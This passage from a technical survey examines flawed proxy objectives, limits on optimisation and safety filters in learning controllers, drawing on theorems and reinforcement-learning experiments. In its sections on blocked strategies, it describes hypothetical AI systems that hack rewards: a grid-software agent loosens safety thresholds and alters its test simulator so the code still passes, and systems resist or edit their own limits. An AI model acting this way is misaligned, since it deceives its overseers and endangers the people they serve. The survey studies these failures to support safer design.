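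Their other remedy is to regularly replace the proxy with one based on whichever attributes matter most at the time. They prove that this improves utility as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world only a little between revisions.

### Proxies that mention everything

The theorems above cover only proxies that omit some attribute people care about. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that Neth criticised the model for this earlier in 2026. A proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Cross and colleagues therefore study tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute people care about but may weigh them differently from how people do.

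They call a proxy η-catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it, by any method, takes the expected true value to η or below. (Here η is a number, not the occupancy measure.) They show that if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when the true value is η or less at some point on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible points from which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

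In the budget example, the frontier is the line from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and the lowest true value on it is 4, at (4, 0). Optimising the proxy 2x + y leads to that point, so this proxy does as much damage as a strongly optimised tradeoff proxy can do in this example. No weighting that counts both outputs as good could take the true value below 4.

When x and y are capped separately, at 2 and 6, and more of either is always better, the frontier is the single corner (2, 6). Optimising any tradeoff proxy leads to that corner, which is also the true optimum. Cross and colleagues mention that such "sturdy" regions exist but consider them unnatural. A controller with clipped outputs can have one if people value the outputs themselves and no shared resource connects them. In most applications, though, people value outcomes such as customer satisfaction, which compete for the same money and time.

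A proxy can lead to the worst feasible point only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, with a point such that no other point is better in every respect or worse in every respect. Cross and colleagues draw a tilted rhombus, in which one weighting of two attributes makes the top-left corner best and another makes the bottom-right corner best.

They also consider what happens if developers require only that the proxy match the true value in nearly all states. Suppose a controller sets two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, making just one turn is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and making both turn causes a crash, worth 0. If the proxy is correct except that it scores the crash 1, a controller that maximises it will cause the crash. For a continuous range of states, they prove that however strict the requirement is, some proxy meets it and still scores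 the worst state highest, because the spike in its score there can be made narrow enough.

A hard limit on the outcome helps here even if the proxy doesn't improve, because the value can't fall below that of the worst state the limits allow. If an interlock prevents both trains from turning, a proxy that is wrong about one remaining state can lower the value to 0.4 at worst.

All these theorems show that a damaging proxy exists. Cross and colleagues point out that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. To estimate that, Cross and colleagues would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce, and they do not have one.

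### Blocking one option at a time

If a limit blocks the best option, the optimiser takes the best one that remains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. He argues that when designers prohibit a specific bad behaviour, an AI system tends to switch to one that is technically different but bad for the same reason. For instance, if the designers of the notification app banned messages after 10 p.m., the app might send a burst at 9:59.

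Geometry supports his claim when the score is concave. If designers block a region around the score's peak, the new optimum must lie on the edge of that region, because anywhere else it would be a second, lower peak, and a concave score has none. If harm also changes gradually from one option to the next, the new optimum is about as harmful as the blocked options just inside the edge. When the score is not concave, the new optimum can be far from the blocked region, and it may be much better or much worse.

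Whether a prohibition works also depends on what else scores well. Suppose a system must choose one of 1,000 plans:

- 899 plans do nothing, with a proxy score and a true value of 0.
- 100 plans are useful, with a proxy score and a true value of 1.
- One plan exploits a loophole, with a proxy score of 3 and a true value of −5.

If only one loophole scores higher than the useful plans, a maximiser chooses that loophole. Once the designers prohibit it, the maximiser chooses a useful plan, so a single patch solves the problem. With 50 such loopholes, they would need 50 prohibitions. Yudkowsky's argument therefore assumes that a capable system has many harmful options that outrank the good ones, and that designers cannot list them all.

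*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the same assumption in its example of a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. The agent's proxy is based on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers could prohibit either change once they had thought of it, but the researchers think there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

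A system may also be able to change the limit itself. Maier and colleagues argue that restrictions on an autonomous system's actions remove high-scoring options, and that strong optimisation therefore favours resisting the restrictions. A system can't change a clip that is a fixed circuit in a motor controller. But if the notification app could edit its own settings, raising its cap from 5 to 6 would bring six more clicks, which is the cap's shadow price. The argument also requires an optimiser that plans far enough ahead to find such a step, and the definition of clipping doesn't specify whether the optimiser can.

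### Goals with a ceiling

Designers could instead put the ceiling on the goal, so that the system has no reason to achieve more than a set amount. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has argued that an agent with such a goal may still behave like a maximiser. The idea has two versions to test, a capped score and a satisficing rule, which work differently.

An agent with a capped score still maximises, and when outcomes are uncertain, extra output can still raise its expected score. In the notification app, if each notification always brings six clicks, three notifications reach the ceiling of 18 and the software gains nothing by sending more. But suppose each notification brings either twelve clicks or none, with equal probability, so that the average is still six. The expected capped score is then 13.5 with three notifications, because there is a good chance of falling short,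 15.4 with four and 16.5 with five. It would keep rising towards 18 without reaching it. The ceiling reduces the gain from each extra notification but doesn't remove it, so the software still sends five, the most its output cap allows.

This result holds only if more output can still reduce the chance of failure. The software would stop earlier if output carried a penalty larger than the shrinking gain. For example, if each notification carried a penalty of 1.5 points, the fifth would not be worth sending, because it adds only about 1.1.

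A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. Armstrong argues that a plan to build a maximiser, or to become one, would usually pass, and that nothing in the satisficer's goal counts against it. His argument shows that the rule permits the plan, but the satisficer won't necessarily choose it, since milder plans pass too. In the example of 1,000 plans, a threshold of 1 leaves 101 acceptable plans, one of which is the loophole. A satisficer that picks among them at random takes the loophole about 1% of the time. One that examines elaborate plans first might take it every time. The danger therefore depends on the order of the search, which the satisficing rule doesn't specify, and on whether the agent can create or modify other agents.

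### Weakening the search

Both problems arise because the optimiser searches thoroughly for high scores. A third kind of proposal keeps the proxy and weakens the search. Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason to do so. They first prove that when an agent is capable enough, a fixed proxy is safe only if it contains a great deal of information about the true objective. Their lower bound on the number of bits required grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome.

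That theorem assumes that knowing the true value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences are more regular, since people who dislike one kind of blackout usually dislike similar ones. A second version lets all outcomes within a group share a value, but still assumes that the groups' values are independent.

Their "Goldilocks' Law" is more hopeful. It concerns an agent that chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

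λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀).

Here P₀ gives equal weight to the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true objective, and λ sets the strength of optimisation. By the theorem, however few bits the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some λ above zero make the agent do better than those starting policies. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others by the true objective.

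For the 1,000 plans, with P₀ uniform, the solution multiplies each plan's probability by e raised to the power λ times its proxy score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one:

| λ | Chance of the loophole | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 20% | −0.63 |
| 3 | 74% | −3.50 |

A little optimisation helps, but more of it does great damage. The theorem does not show designers how to find the right λ, and it does not guarantee that their proxy will be useful at any λ. It also concerns a penalty on distance from P₀, not a clip. The KL divergence imposes one hard limit, because it is infinite if P gives any weight to a policy outside P₀'s set. In the symmetric case the researchers have in mind, that set includes every policy, so the limit rules out no policies.

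Jessica Taylor's quantilizers weaken the search in a different way, by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution. Discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by at most 1/f, so the expected harm is at most 1/f times that of a plan drawn from the trusted distribution. This bound applies to any kind of harm, including kinds the designers haven't thought of. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs to limit optimisation pressure.

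In the example, a plan chosen at random has an expected harm of 0.005 units, because the loophole does 5 units of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen.

| Fraction kept | Expected true value | Bound on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | −5 | 5 |

The actual expected harm equals the bound in every row because the loophole always ranks first. At 10%, the quantilizer does much better than the penalised agent, whose expected true value does not exceed about 0.15 at any λ. The penalised agent gives the loophole extra weight because the loophole's score is so high. The quantilizer uses only the loophole's rank, so its results would not change if the loophole scored 300 instead of 3.

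The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If one in ten plans drawn from it were catastrophic, every plan in the top tenth could be catastrophic. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. When harm depends on a sequence of choices, the factor 1/f applies at each step, so ten choices with f = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times more likely than under the trusted distribution. Taylor's method avoids this only if the quantilizer chooses the whole sequence at once, which requires a trusted distribution over entire sequences.

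## Experiments on where limited controllers settle

When the objective does not penalise outputs, an exact optimiser usually drives them to their limits, but a learning algorithm may stop short. In 2021, Seyde and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms also settle at the limits.

### Simulated bodies with limited torques

The experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that a policy moves by applying limited forces and torques. The eight tasks included swinging up a pole hinged to a cart, spinning an object with a finger, running on four legs, and walking as a humanoid or as a simpler two-legged "walker". Only the rewards for cart-pole swing-up and humanoid walking include a penalty for large outputs.

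For each task, they trained two kinds of policy. A Gaussian policy draws each output from a bell curve and can use the whole range. A bang-bang policy can choose only the lowest or highest value of each output. If good control required intermediate torques, the bang-bang policy would do clearly worse.

They repeated the comparison with four learning algorithms. PPO learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour, SAC and MPO reuse stored experience, and DreamerV2 learns a model of the task from images. With all four, the bang-bang policies scored about as well as the Gaussian ones on most tasks. The exceptions were DreamerV2 on finger spinning; SAC on the cart-pole tasks, where the bang-bang policy tended to stop improving too early; and cart-pole swing-up, where the penalty for large outputs lowered the bang-bang score.

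Similar scores show that extreme outputs are good enough, but a Gaussian policy might reach the same score without them. To check, the researchers ran Gaussian policies trained with MPO for 1,000 steps and sorted each output into one of 11 bins. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the outputs were concentrated in the two end bins, although the policies could have used any value in between.

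Exploration might still explain the equal scores. A bang-bang policy always acts at full strength, so it explores more widely during training and may find rewards sooner, which could make up for cruder control later. To remove this advantage, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to copy a trained Gaussian policy, so that learning did not depend on finding rewards through exploration. For the bang-bang copies, they converted each of the original policy's outputs into one of the two extremes. These copies did about as well as Gaussian copies on every task except humanoid walking.

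The imitation test shows that intermediate values added little to the teacher's performance, but not that the teacher avoided them, because an output of 0.6 would also have been converted into an extreme. The evidence that the teacher avoided them comes from the histograms, which cover only MPO. For the other three algorithms, the evidence is the scores.

### Costs that keep outputs inside the range

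The cart-pole policy pushed at full force to swing the pole up, then used forces near zero to keep it balanced. Seyde and colleagues class the penalty on force in this task as quadratic, which makes the best output clip(σ/2, −1, 1), where σ measures how much a push adds to the future score. While the pole hangs down, a push adds a lot to the future score, so the clip holds the output at a limit. Once the pole is upright, a strong push in either direction mostly does harm, so the best output is close to zero.

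The bang-bang policy also swung the pole up and balanced it using only full force, and its movements looked optimal. It lost points only because it kept incurring the penalty on those forces. So holding the target didn't require small forces, and they were better because of the penalty.

A simpler task, swinging up a pendulum, allowed a cleaner test because the researchers could change the charge and leave everything else alone. They calculated the best policy for each version numerically and compared it with the learned ones:

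- With no charge, the best policy was bang-bang, and a bang-bang learner found it fastest.
- With a charge of |a|, the best policy used full force or none. A learner restricted to those three values was much slower than a Gaussian one, because it often chose zero and so explored little.
- With a charge of a², the best policy used intermediate values. The Gaussian learner could represent it, while the bang-bang learner kept paying for full force.

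The theory therefore predicted the form of the best policy in all three versions, but not which learner would reach it first.

The humanoid walking task also penalises large outputs, but the use of extreme outputs still varied between joints and between training runs that differed only in their random seed. A penalty therefore does not guarantee smooth behaviour, probably because some runs settled on a gait that worked well enough but still relied on large switches in output.

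### Action penalties and their price

Bang-bang control wastes energy and wears out parts on real machines because it switches constantly. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for large outputs from the reward. Seyde and colleagues tested a quadratic penalty on output size, a penalty on the change from one output to the next, and both together, on the walker and the quadruped. The Gaussian policies' outputs became smaller and smoother, but their gaits became only slightly more robust, and the quadruped's score on the original reward fell.

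The researchers trained both bang-bang and Gaussian policies on bodies with altered mass, shape or friction. They also tested trained policies with delayed, noisy or frozen sensors and with control rates cut to as little as a tenth of normal. The two kinds of policy coped about equally well, probably because a heavy body responds slowly and smooths out rapid switching. Simulated bodies do not wear out, however, so these tests do not address wear, the main engineering objection to bang-bang control.

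Penalties did more damage when rewards were rare. In one set of tasks, the policy received no reward until it was already performing fairly well, and the penalty was half the average squared output. The Gaussian policies ended with a total score of zero. Until a policy finds the reward, it receives only the penalty. It can eliminate the penalty by keeping still, but then it never finds the reward.

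The bang-bang policies solved the same tasks. Every output was either −1 or 1, so the penalty was 0.5 at each step and could not influence which one the policy chose. A penalty can therefore move the optimum away from the limits and also prevent a learner from finding that optimum.

### Settings that drift to their bounds

Designers also limit settings that a controller adjusts slowly. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, simulated a care home with 30 elderly residents for 200 days. The aim was to reduce loneliness, measured from 0 to 1, and the controller had three settings:

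- the intensity of social events, between 0.8 and 1.5
- the probability of a visit to an eligible resident, between 0.15 and 0.5
- the level of loneliness above which a resident is eligible, between 0.4 and 0.6

Every seven days Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, rated how much the loneliest residents needed visits and social events. If the average rating for visits was above 0.75, a fixed rule raised the visit probability by 0.05 and lowered the eligibility threshold by 0.02, except where a value had already reached its bound.

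The visit probability rose from 0.3 to its maximum by day 134, and the visit threshold fell from 0.6 to its minimum by day 176. The intensity of social events stayed at 1.0 because the ratings never met the condition for raising it.

This outcome was built into the rule, which can only raise the visit probability and only lower the threshold. Four triggers bring the probability to its bound, and ten bring the threshold to its own. The rule does not depend on whether the last change reduced loneliness. Its drift to the bounds is therefore weak evidence about optimisers, which change a setting because the score improves.

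In another condition, the language model chose the settings itself within the same bounds. Its choices oscillated instead of moving steadily to the bounds. Final loneliness averaged 0.687, compared with 0.607 under the rule and 0.674 with settings that never changed. Zhong and colleagues attribute the rule's better result to its small, consistent steps. But the rule also ended up sending more visits to more residents, which may be the whole explanation. None of the five conditions kept both visit settings at their bounds from the first day, which would have distinguished the two explanations. When the researchers raised the rule's trigger from 0.75 to 0.85, loneliness rose from 0.636 to 0.680 in the two starting networks they tested, close to the level with unchanging settings. This fits the explanation that the extra visits reduced loneliness.

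The language model's results also show that a controller can stay off its bounds because it optimises badly. The model kept changing its settings but did no better than it would have by leaving them alone.

*GA-Agent* (Narimani and Emami, 2026) describes a clearer case of optimisation reaching a bound. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it over many generations by recombining and altering the best ones. Engineers sometimes use a second genetic algorithm to tune the first. If the second can also choose the first's population size and number of generations, both tend to rise to their maximum, because a larger search finds slightly better solutions and the score doesn't penalise computing time. Narimani and Emami avoided the problem by fixing both numbers in advance.

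### Saturation as a warning sign

The paper's own system, GA-Agent, replaces the second genetic algorithm with a language model. The first genetic algorithm still searches for the three gains of a PID controller, a standard industrial controller that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. After each search, the language model can change each gain's allowed range and the weights of the four measures in the score, which are tracking error, settling time, overshoot and control effort.

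GA-Agent flags any gain that ends within 5% of a bound. The prompt then gives the language model instructions that depend on how performance is changing:

- If performance is improving, widen the range, because the best value may lie outside it.
- If performance is stagnant or getting worse, lower the upper bound, because the search may be stuck at a poor local optimum.
- If two reductions in a row have failed to keep the gain off its upper bound, widen the range after all.

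The researchers wrote these rules, so the idea that saturation could be a symptom came from them, not from the model. Under the rules, the same symptom can have opposite causes.

In one documented run, the task was to control the depth of an underwater vehicle. The first search produced a proportional gain of 169 and a derivative gain of 48.2, the second of which was close enough to its bound to be flagged. Tracking error, settling time and overshoot all met their targets, but control effort was 0.95 against a target of 0.1. Control effort is the average size of the executed output as a fraction of its limit, so the vehicle was using nearly full force all the time. The language model responded by lowering the upper bounds and putting more weight on effort:

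| Search | Bound on proportional gain | Bound on derivative gain | Weight on effort | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | low | 0.95 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.291 |
| 3 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 50 | 15 | 30 | 0.092 |

Narimani and Emami emphasise the narrower ranges, but the model changed the weights in the same steps, so the run does not separate the two effects. In the fourth search, the ranges stayed the same while the weight on effort and the size of the search increased, and effort still fell by more than half. The final gains, 9.6 and 2.8, were far below even the tightened bounds, and the original ranges already allowed them.

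An ordinary genetic algorithm with the original ranges and the same total number of evaluations ended at gains of 27 and 7.8, with an effort of 0.14. The very high gains in the first search were therefore at least partly due to stopping after about 100 evaluations, which shows that a gain near its bound can result from ending a search too early.

Across eight simulated tasks, GA-Agent met all its performance targets in every run, while a genetic algorithm with fixed settings met 81% on average. The different prompt formats tested all contained the same rules, so the contribution of the saturation rules is unknown.

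### A clip on the safeguard

A limit can also restrict the mechanism that enforces another limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) simulates a building in which a supervisor picks one of eight thermostat schedules each day. The supervisor has to minimise energy use while keeping average discomfort at or below 10 kelvin-hours a day. One kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfortable range.

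The supervisor rates each schedule by its predicted energy use plus μ times its predicted discomfort, and favours schedules with low totals. Each day, the algorithm sets the weight μ to the smallest value that brings predicted discomfort down to the budget, but it clips μ at an upper limit. The default limit is 18, far above the weight of 0.31 that the best policy within the budget requires. That weight is the budget's shadow price in the study's scaled units.

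The researchers set the clip to 0.1 to test the effect of a limit that was too low. The weight stayed at that limit for the whole run, and discomfort stayed near 29, almost three times the budget. The supervisor's energy score of 0.057 was better than the 0.099 of the best policy within the budget only because it exceeded the discomfort budget. With a clip of 5 or 10, discomfort settled close to the budget within about 2,500 simulated days, and the energy score was 0.101.

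The equivalence between a limit and a penalty can explain the size of the overshoot. In a separate experiment that varied the budget, Pandit and colleagues found that a budget of 30 had a shadow price of about 0.10. A supervisor whose weight is stuck at 0.1 should therefore behave roughly as if its budget were 30, and its discomfort was 29. Setting the clip to 0.1 would in effect have tripled the budget.

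The same thing happened with a simulated drone. Keeping its average overshoot within 1.75 centimetres required a weight of 1.16. With the weight clipped at 0.1, the overshoot stayed near 2.0 centimetres, about what it would have been with no budget.

In this algorithm, a weight that stays at its clipping limit reliably signals a problem, because the algorithm uses the highest allowed weight only when no smaller one would bring the predicted cost within the budget. In these runs, even the highest allowed weight was too small.

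### When a saturated output is correct

No such inference is possible for the walker's joints, because the histogram of outputs would be identical whether or not the policy did what the designers wanted. Full torque is a good way to walk as measured by the walker's reward, and that is enough if the designers only want a fast learner in a simulation. But if they want a robot whose gearbox lasts for years, the reward is a proxy that leaves out wear, and the same policy raises the reward while wearing out the gearbox.

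In the care home, more visits reduced loneliness, so the rule was right to increase them by the measure the researchers chose. But visits also take up staff time, and although Zhong and colleagues counted the visits, they did not model staffing constraints or include any cost in the objective. Whether the maximum was the right number depends on what else the staff could have done with that time.

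The building study provides more evidence than the work by Seyde and colleagues because its researchers varied the limit and also measured discomfort, which the energy score leaves out. Raising the clip from 0.1 to 5 changed the supervisor's behaviour, but raising it from 5 to 10 made no difference, so the clip was binding only at its lowest setting. At that setting, the energy score improved but discomfort increased. Seyde and colleagues varied masses, friction and sensors but not the torque limits, so their histograms show where the outputs settled but not how much more reward the policies would have gained from stronger motors.

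## Experiments on what a policy learns behind a clip

When an output stays at its limit, the controller's value before clipping may be slightly or far above that limit. The difference matters when conditions or the limit change.

### Integrator windup

The simplest case involves no learning. An integrating controller adds up the error over time, and its raw output is that running total times a gain. A heater with such a controller gets more power for every second the room stays too cold. Suppose the gain is 1, the upper limit is 4, and the error is +1 for ten seconds, then −1.

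| Seconds | Error | Raw output | Executed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | changes from +1 to −1 | 10 | 4 |
| 13 | −1 | 7 | 4 |
| 16 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| 18 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The raw output climbs to 10 while the executed output stays at 4. After the error changes sign, the running total takes six seconds to fall back to 4. The heater runs at full power during those six seconds, although the room is already too warm. Engineers call this *integrator windup*.

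*Anti-windup* stops the running total from growing while the output is at its limit. In the example, the raw output would then stop at 4, and the executed output would start to fall as soon as the error changed sign.

A learned policy that draws its outputs from a bell curve can have a similar problem, because ordinary training does not keep the curve's mean within the limits. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) call this "action windup" in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*. They trained such a policy to guide a simulated space shuttle during re-entry, and added a term to the training objective that keeps the mean within the limits. In their simulations, this term raised the average total reward per run.

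An integrator winds up within seconds and unwinds after the error reverses, but a policy stores the excess in its weights, where it remains until further training changes them.

### Random outputs and the clipped gradient

A policy that draws its outputs at random scores better if its mean is above the limit. In the notification app, each notification brings six clicks and the cap is 5. Suppose the number of notifications can be fractional, and the policy draws it from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean is 5, half of the draws fall short of the cap and lose clicks. A higher mean makes this rarer:

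| Mean raw output | Draws below the cap | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 27.6 |
| 6 | 16% | 29.5 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 29.95 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 29.998 |

So raising the policy's mean output from 5 to 8 increases the average number of clicks, even though a single raw output of 8 gets no more clicks than a raw output of 5. The gain shrinks quickly as the mean rises, and going from 7 to 8 adds only about 0.05 clicks. Narrowing the policy's spread could bring the same benefit, but training algorithms often keep some randomness so that the policy goes on exploring.

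Policy-gradient algorithms learn from these draws. After each one, the algorithm makes the raw output it has just tried more likely, in proportion to the score. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a raw output u moves the mean in proportion to

score × (u − μ)/σ².

If the mean is 5, raw outputs of 5.1 and 7 both lead to five notifications and 30 clicks. But the upward update to the mean is 3 for 5.1 and 60 for 7, before the algorithm multiplies both by its learning rate. This difference is noise, because the software did the same thing in both cases.

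Fujita and Maeda remove this noise. For any raw output above the limit, they replace its probability density with the total probability of exceeding the limit. In the example, every raw output above 5 then pushes the mean up by 24 units, the average of the original pushes from all raw outputs above the limit. The new gradient estimate is therefore still correct on average but varies less. They prove this for a single output, and for several outputs if the policy draws each one independently in a given state. On a small test problem, they estimated each gradient 10,000 times with both methods, and the averages were nearly equal. On simulated bodies, policies trained with the new estimate generally performed better.

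Since the average push is unchanged, the clipped gradient doesn't keep the mean inside the limit. Suppose the mean has already reached 9, where almost every draw is above the cap. Neither gradient brings it back to 5. The ordinary pushes point up and down at random and average almost zero, so the mean wanders, though it wanders less in the many algorithms that subtract a typical score first. With the clipped gradient, each push is close to zero, so the mean stays near 9.

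Fujita and Maeda also consider a reward that depends on the raw output, such as a penalty for going too far out of bounds. Raw outputs beyond the limit then earn different immediate rewards, so the clipped gradient no longer applies to the immediate reward. It still applies to all later rewards, because these depend only on the action the system executed.

### A flat critic and a vanishing gradient

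Many algorithms also train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the future score. In one common type, the critic rates each possible output in a given state, and the algorithm moves the policy in the direction that raises the rating. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of adding a filter to such an algorithm.

If the filter is part of the environment, the critic rates raw outputs. In the notification app, an accurate critic would rate a raw output u at 6u up to the cap and at 30 above it. The slope above the cap is zero, so a policy that requests 8 gets no signal to request more or less. Markgraf and colleagues prove that action aliasing has this effect with any filter that picks the nearest safe action.

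If the filter is part of the policy, the critic rates only executed outputs. Its slope at 5 is then 6, but to update the policy, the algorithm multiplies this slope by the change in the executed output per unit of change in the raw output. When the raw output is above the cap, that change is zero, so the product is too.

When a policy with several outputs trains behind a clip, it loses the signal only for outputs that are beyond their limits. In the earlier example, x had a limit of 1, and clipping the unlimited optimum gave (x, y) = (1, 3) instead of the better (1, 1). A policy trained behind that clip gets no signal for x while its raw x is above 1, but it still gets one for y and can learn to lower y to 1. If y also had a limit and both raw outputs were beyond their limits, the policy would get no signal at all.

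A flat critic can hold an output at a limit even if the score does not rise towards it. Suppose the designers replaced the proxy with the true value, 6u − u², which is highest at 3. If the policy outputs 8 at the start of training, the clip reduces this to 5. Every raw output above 5 gets the same score, so an accurate critic is flat around 8 and the software keeps sending five notifications. Random draws could move the policy off the limit, but only if some of them fell below 5. A saturated output is therefore weaker evidence of an incentive than it looks. Markgraf and colleagues show a similar failure for a single state of a simulated quadrotor. After 50 updates with the filter in the environment, the raw action was still outside the safe set, and the executed action wasn't the best safe one.

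The paper also proves that the best achievable score is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Any policy followed by the filter behaves like some safe policy, and a policy in the filtered environment can reproduce any safe policy by choosing raw outputs that the filter turns into the safe policy's outputs. For algorithms such as A2C, whose critic rates states rather than outputs, the two arrangements also produce identical updates.

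With TD3, which learns one definite output for each state, the arrangements can give different results. A learned critic is rarely exactly flat, and its errors may leave enough slope to bring the policy back. The zero in the filter's own derivative is exact. This suggests that TD3 should learn better with the filter in the environment, and Markgraf and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks:

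- balancing a pendulum
- holding a quadrotor steady with two thrusts
- steering a "seeker" around three obstacles to a goal
- running a building's battery and heat pump at low cost while keeping the temperature close to a target

Returns on these tasks are negative, so values closer to zero are better. With the filter in the environment, the quadrotor's return was −49 instead of −66, the seeker's was −34 instead of −51, and the building's was −16 instead of −26. On the pendulum, the filter in the policy did slightly better, with a return of −10.5 instead of −11.5.

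### Penalties on the gap

A common remedy is to subtract w × (raw − executed)² from the reward, where w sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a penalty on large outputs, this one is zero while the raw output is inside the limits. Outside them, where the reward would otherwise be flat, it creates a slope back towards the limit. In the example where the score peaks at 3, the penalty would bring the raw output down from 8 to 5, and the slope of the score would then bring it down to 3.

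Any positive w is enough to keep an exact optimiser's raw output from exceeding the cap. In the original notification app, a raw output of 5 earns as many clicks as 8 and avoids the penalty. For a random policy, the best mean balances the penalty on draws above the cap against the clicks lost on draws below it. With a standard deviation of 1, that mean is about 6.6 for w = 0.1, 5.6 for w = 1 and 4.5 for w = 10. Only w = 10 puts the mean below the cap, and expected clicks then fall to about 26.

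Markgraf and colleagues made the filter part of the environment and trained policies with four strengths of penalty. The table gives the average number of times the filter intervened and the return, without a penalty and with the strongest penalty, w = 2.

| Task and algorithm | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, w = 2 | Return, no penalty | Return, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
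| Pendulum, A2C | 170 | 39 | −177 | −156 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 | 46 | −49 | −43 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | 200 | 80 | −66 | −52 |
| Seeker, TD3 | 84 | 97 | −34 | −48 |
| Seeker, A2C | 57 | 100 | −19 | −56 |
| Building, TD3 | 17 | 0 | −16 | −21 |
| Building, A2C | 17 | 2 | −14.1 | −13.4 |

The penalty worked best on the quadrotor, where the filter had intervened almost constantly and the best action is often well inside the safe set. On the pendulum with TD3, there were almost no interventions to prevent, and the penalty made the result worse. On the pendulum with A2C, a penalty of 0.5 helped far more than the strongest one, cutting interventions to 0.5 and improving the return to −25.

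On the seeker task, the strongest penalty lowered the return and increased the number of interventions. At least one obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the most direct action is usually unsafe and the best safe action is on the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of weighing the task against safety. They report how many interventions occurred but not how large they were, so the policy may have replaced a few large corrections with many small ones.

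If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing signal, because the algorithm still multiplies the penalty's signal by zero. One alternative adds the squared gap between the raw and filtered outputs directly to the policy's training objective. This can pull the raw output back to the edge of the safe set but no further, because the gap is zero inside the set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that predicts all future gaps, so the policy can also learn to avoid situations where the filter will soon intervene.

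On the quadrotor with w = 2, the direct term improved the return from −66 to −49 but barely reduced interventions, from 200 to 193. The separate critic improved the return to −44 and cut interventions to 135. On the seeker task, where the best action is at the edge, the direct term gave better returns than the separate critic. Both methods took roughly 4 to 13 times as much computing time as training with the filter in the environment.

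### Taking the filter away

*Safety Filtering While Training* tested policies with the filter on and then with it off. The task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure-eight in five seconds. The reward depended only on how closely the drone followed the path, and a perfect flight would score 250. But the drone had to stay within a space 5% smaller than the path, so it could not follow the whole path without breaking a limit. The filter simulated the next 20 steps and changed the policy's thrusts only as much as needed to keep the drone within its limits.

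Some policies trained without the filter. Others trained with it, started every run from a state the filter could keep safe, and paid a penalty of α times the squared gap between raw and executed thrusts. The researchers trained each kind five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
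|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 ± 17 | 222 ± 14 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 ± 14 | 11 ± 16 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 ± 14 | 31 ± 45 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 ± 14 | 211 ± 50 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 ± 13 | 202 ± 19 |

The policies with α = 0.1 and α = 1 were the best of all with the filter on, but could hardly follow the path with it off. Filtered flights differed little between α = 1 and α = 10, although the raw outputs that the filter was correcting were evidently very different.

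The average return at α = 10 did not change when the researchers removed the filter, but its standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights went much worse than others. One possible reason is that these policies had almost no experience outside the limits, so a small error could take the drone into states it had not trained in. They broke a limit in only 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for policies that trained with neither filter nor penalty.

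With the filter off, policies from every group broke the limits, although those trained with larger penalties did so less often. The policy trained without filter or penalty scored 222 with the filter off and 200 with it on, which is consistent with flying outside the allowed space still earning more reward. A high return with the filter off therefore does not mean the policy stayed within the limits.

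The comparison between values of α is less confounded than the comparison with unfiltered training, because the filtered policies also had safe starting states. Conflict with the filter was also partly visible in the executed outputs. The thrusts can chatter when a policy repeatedly requests something the filter disallows, and their measured rate of change fell from 9.4 at α = 0.1 to 3.8 at α = 10.

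The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie with the filter on. In those flights, a policy trained with the filter and α = 1 scored 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for one trained with neither filter nor penalty. They report only simulated results for the test with the filter removed.

### Designs that keep the filter on

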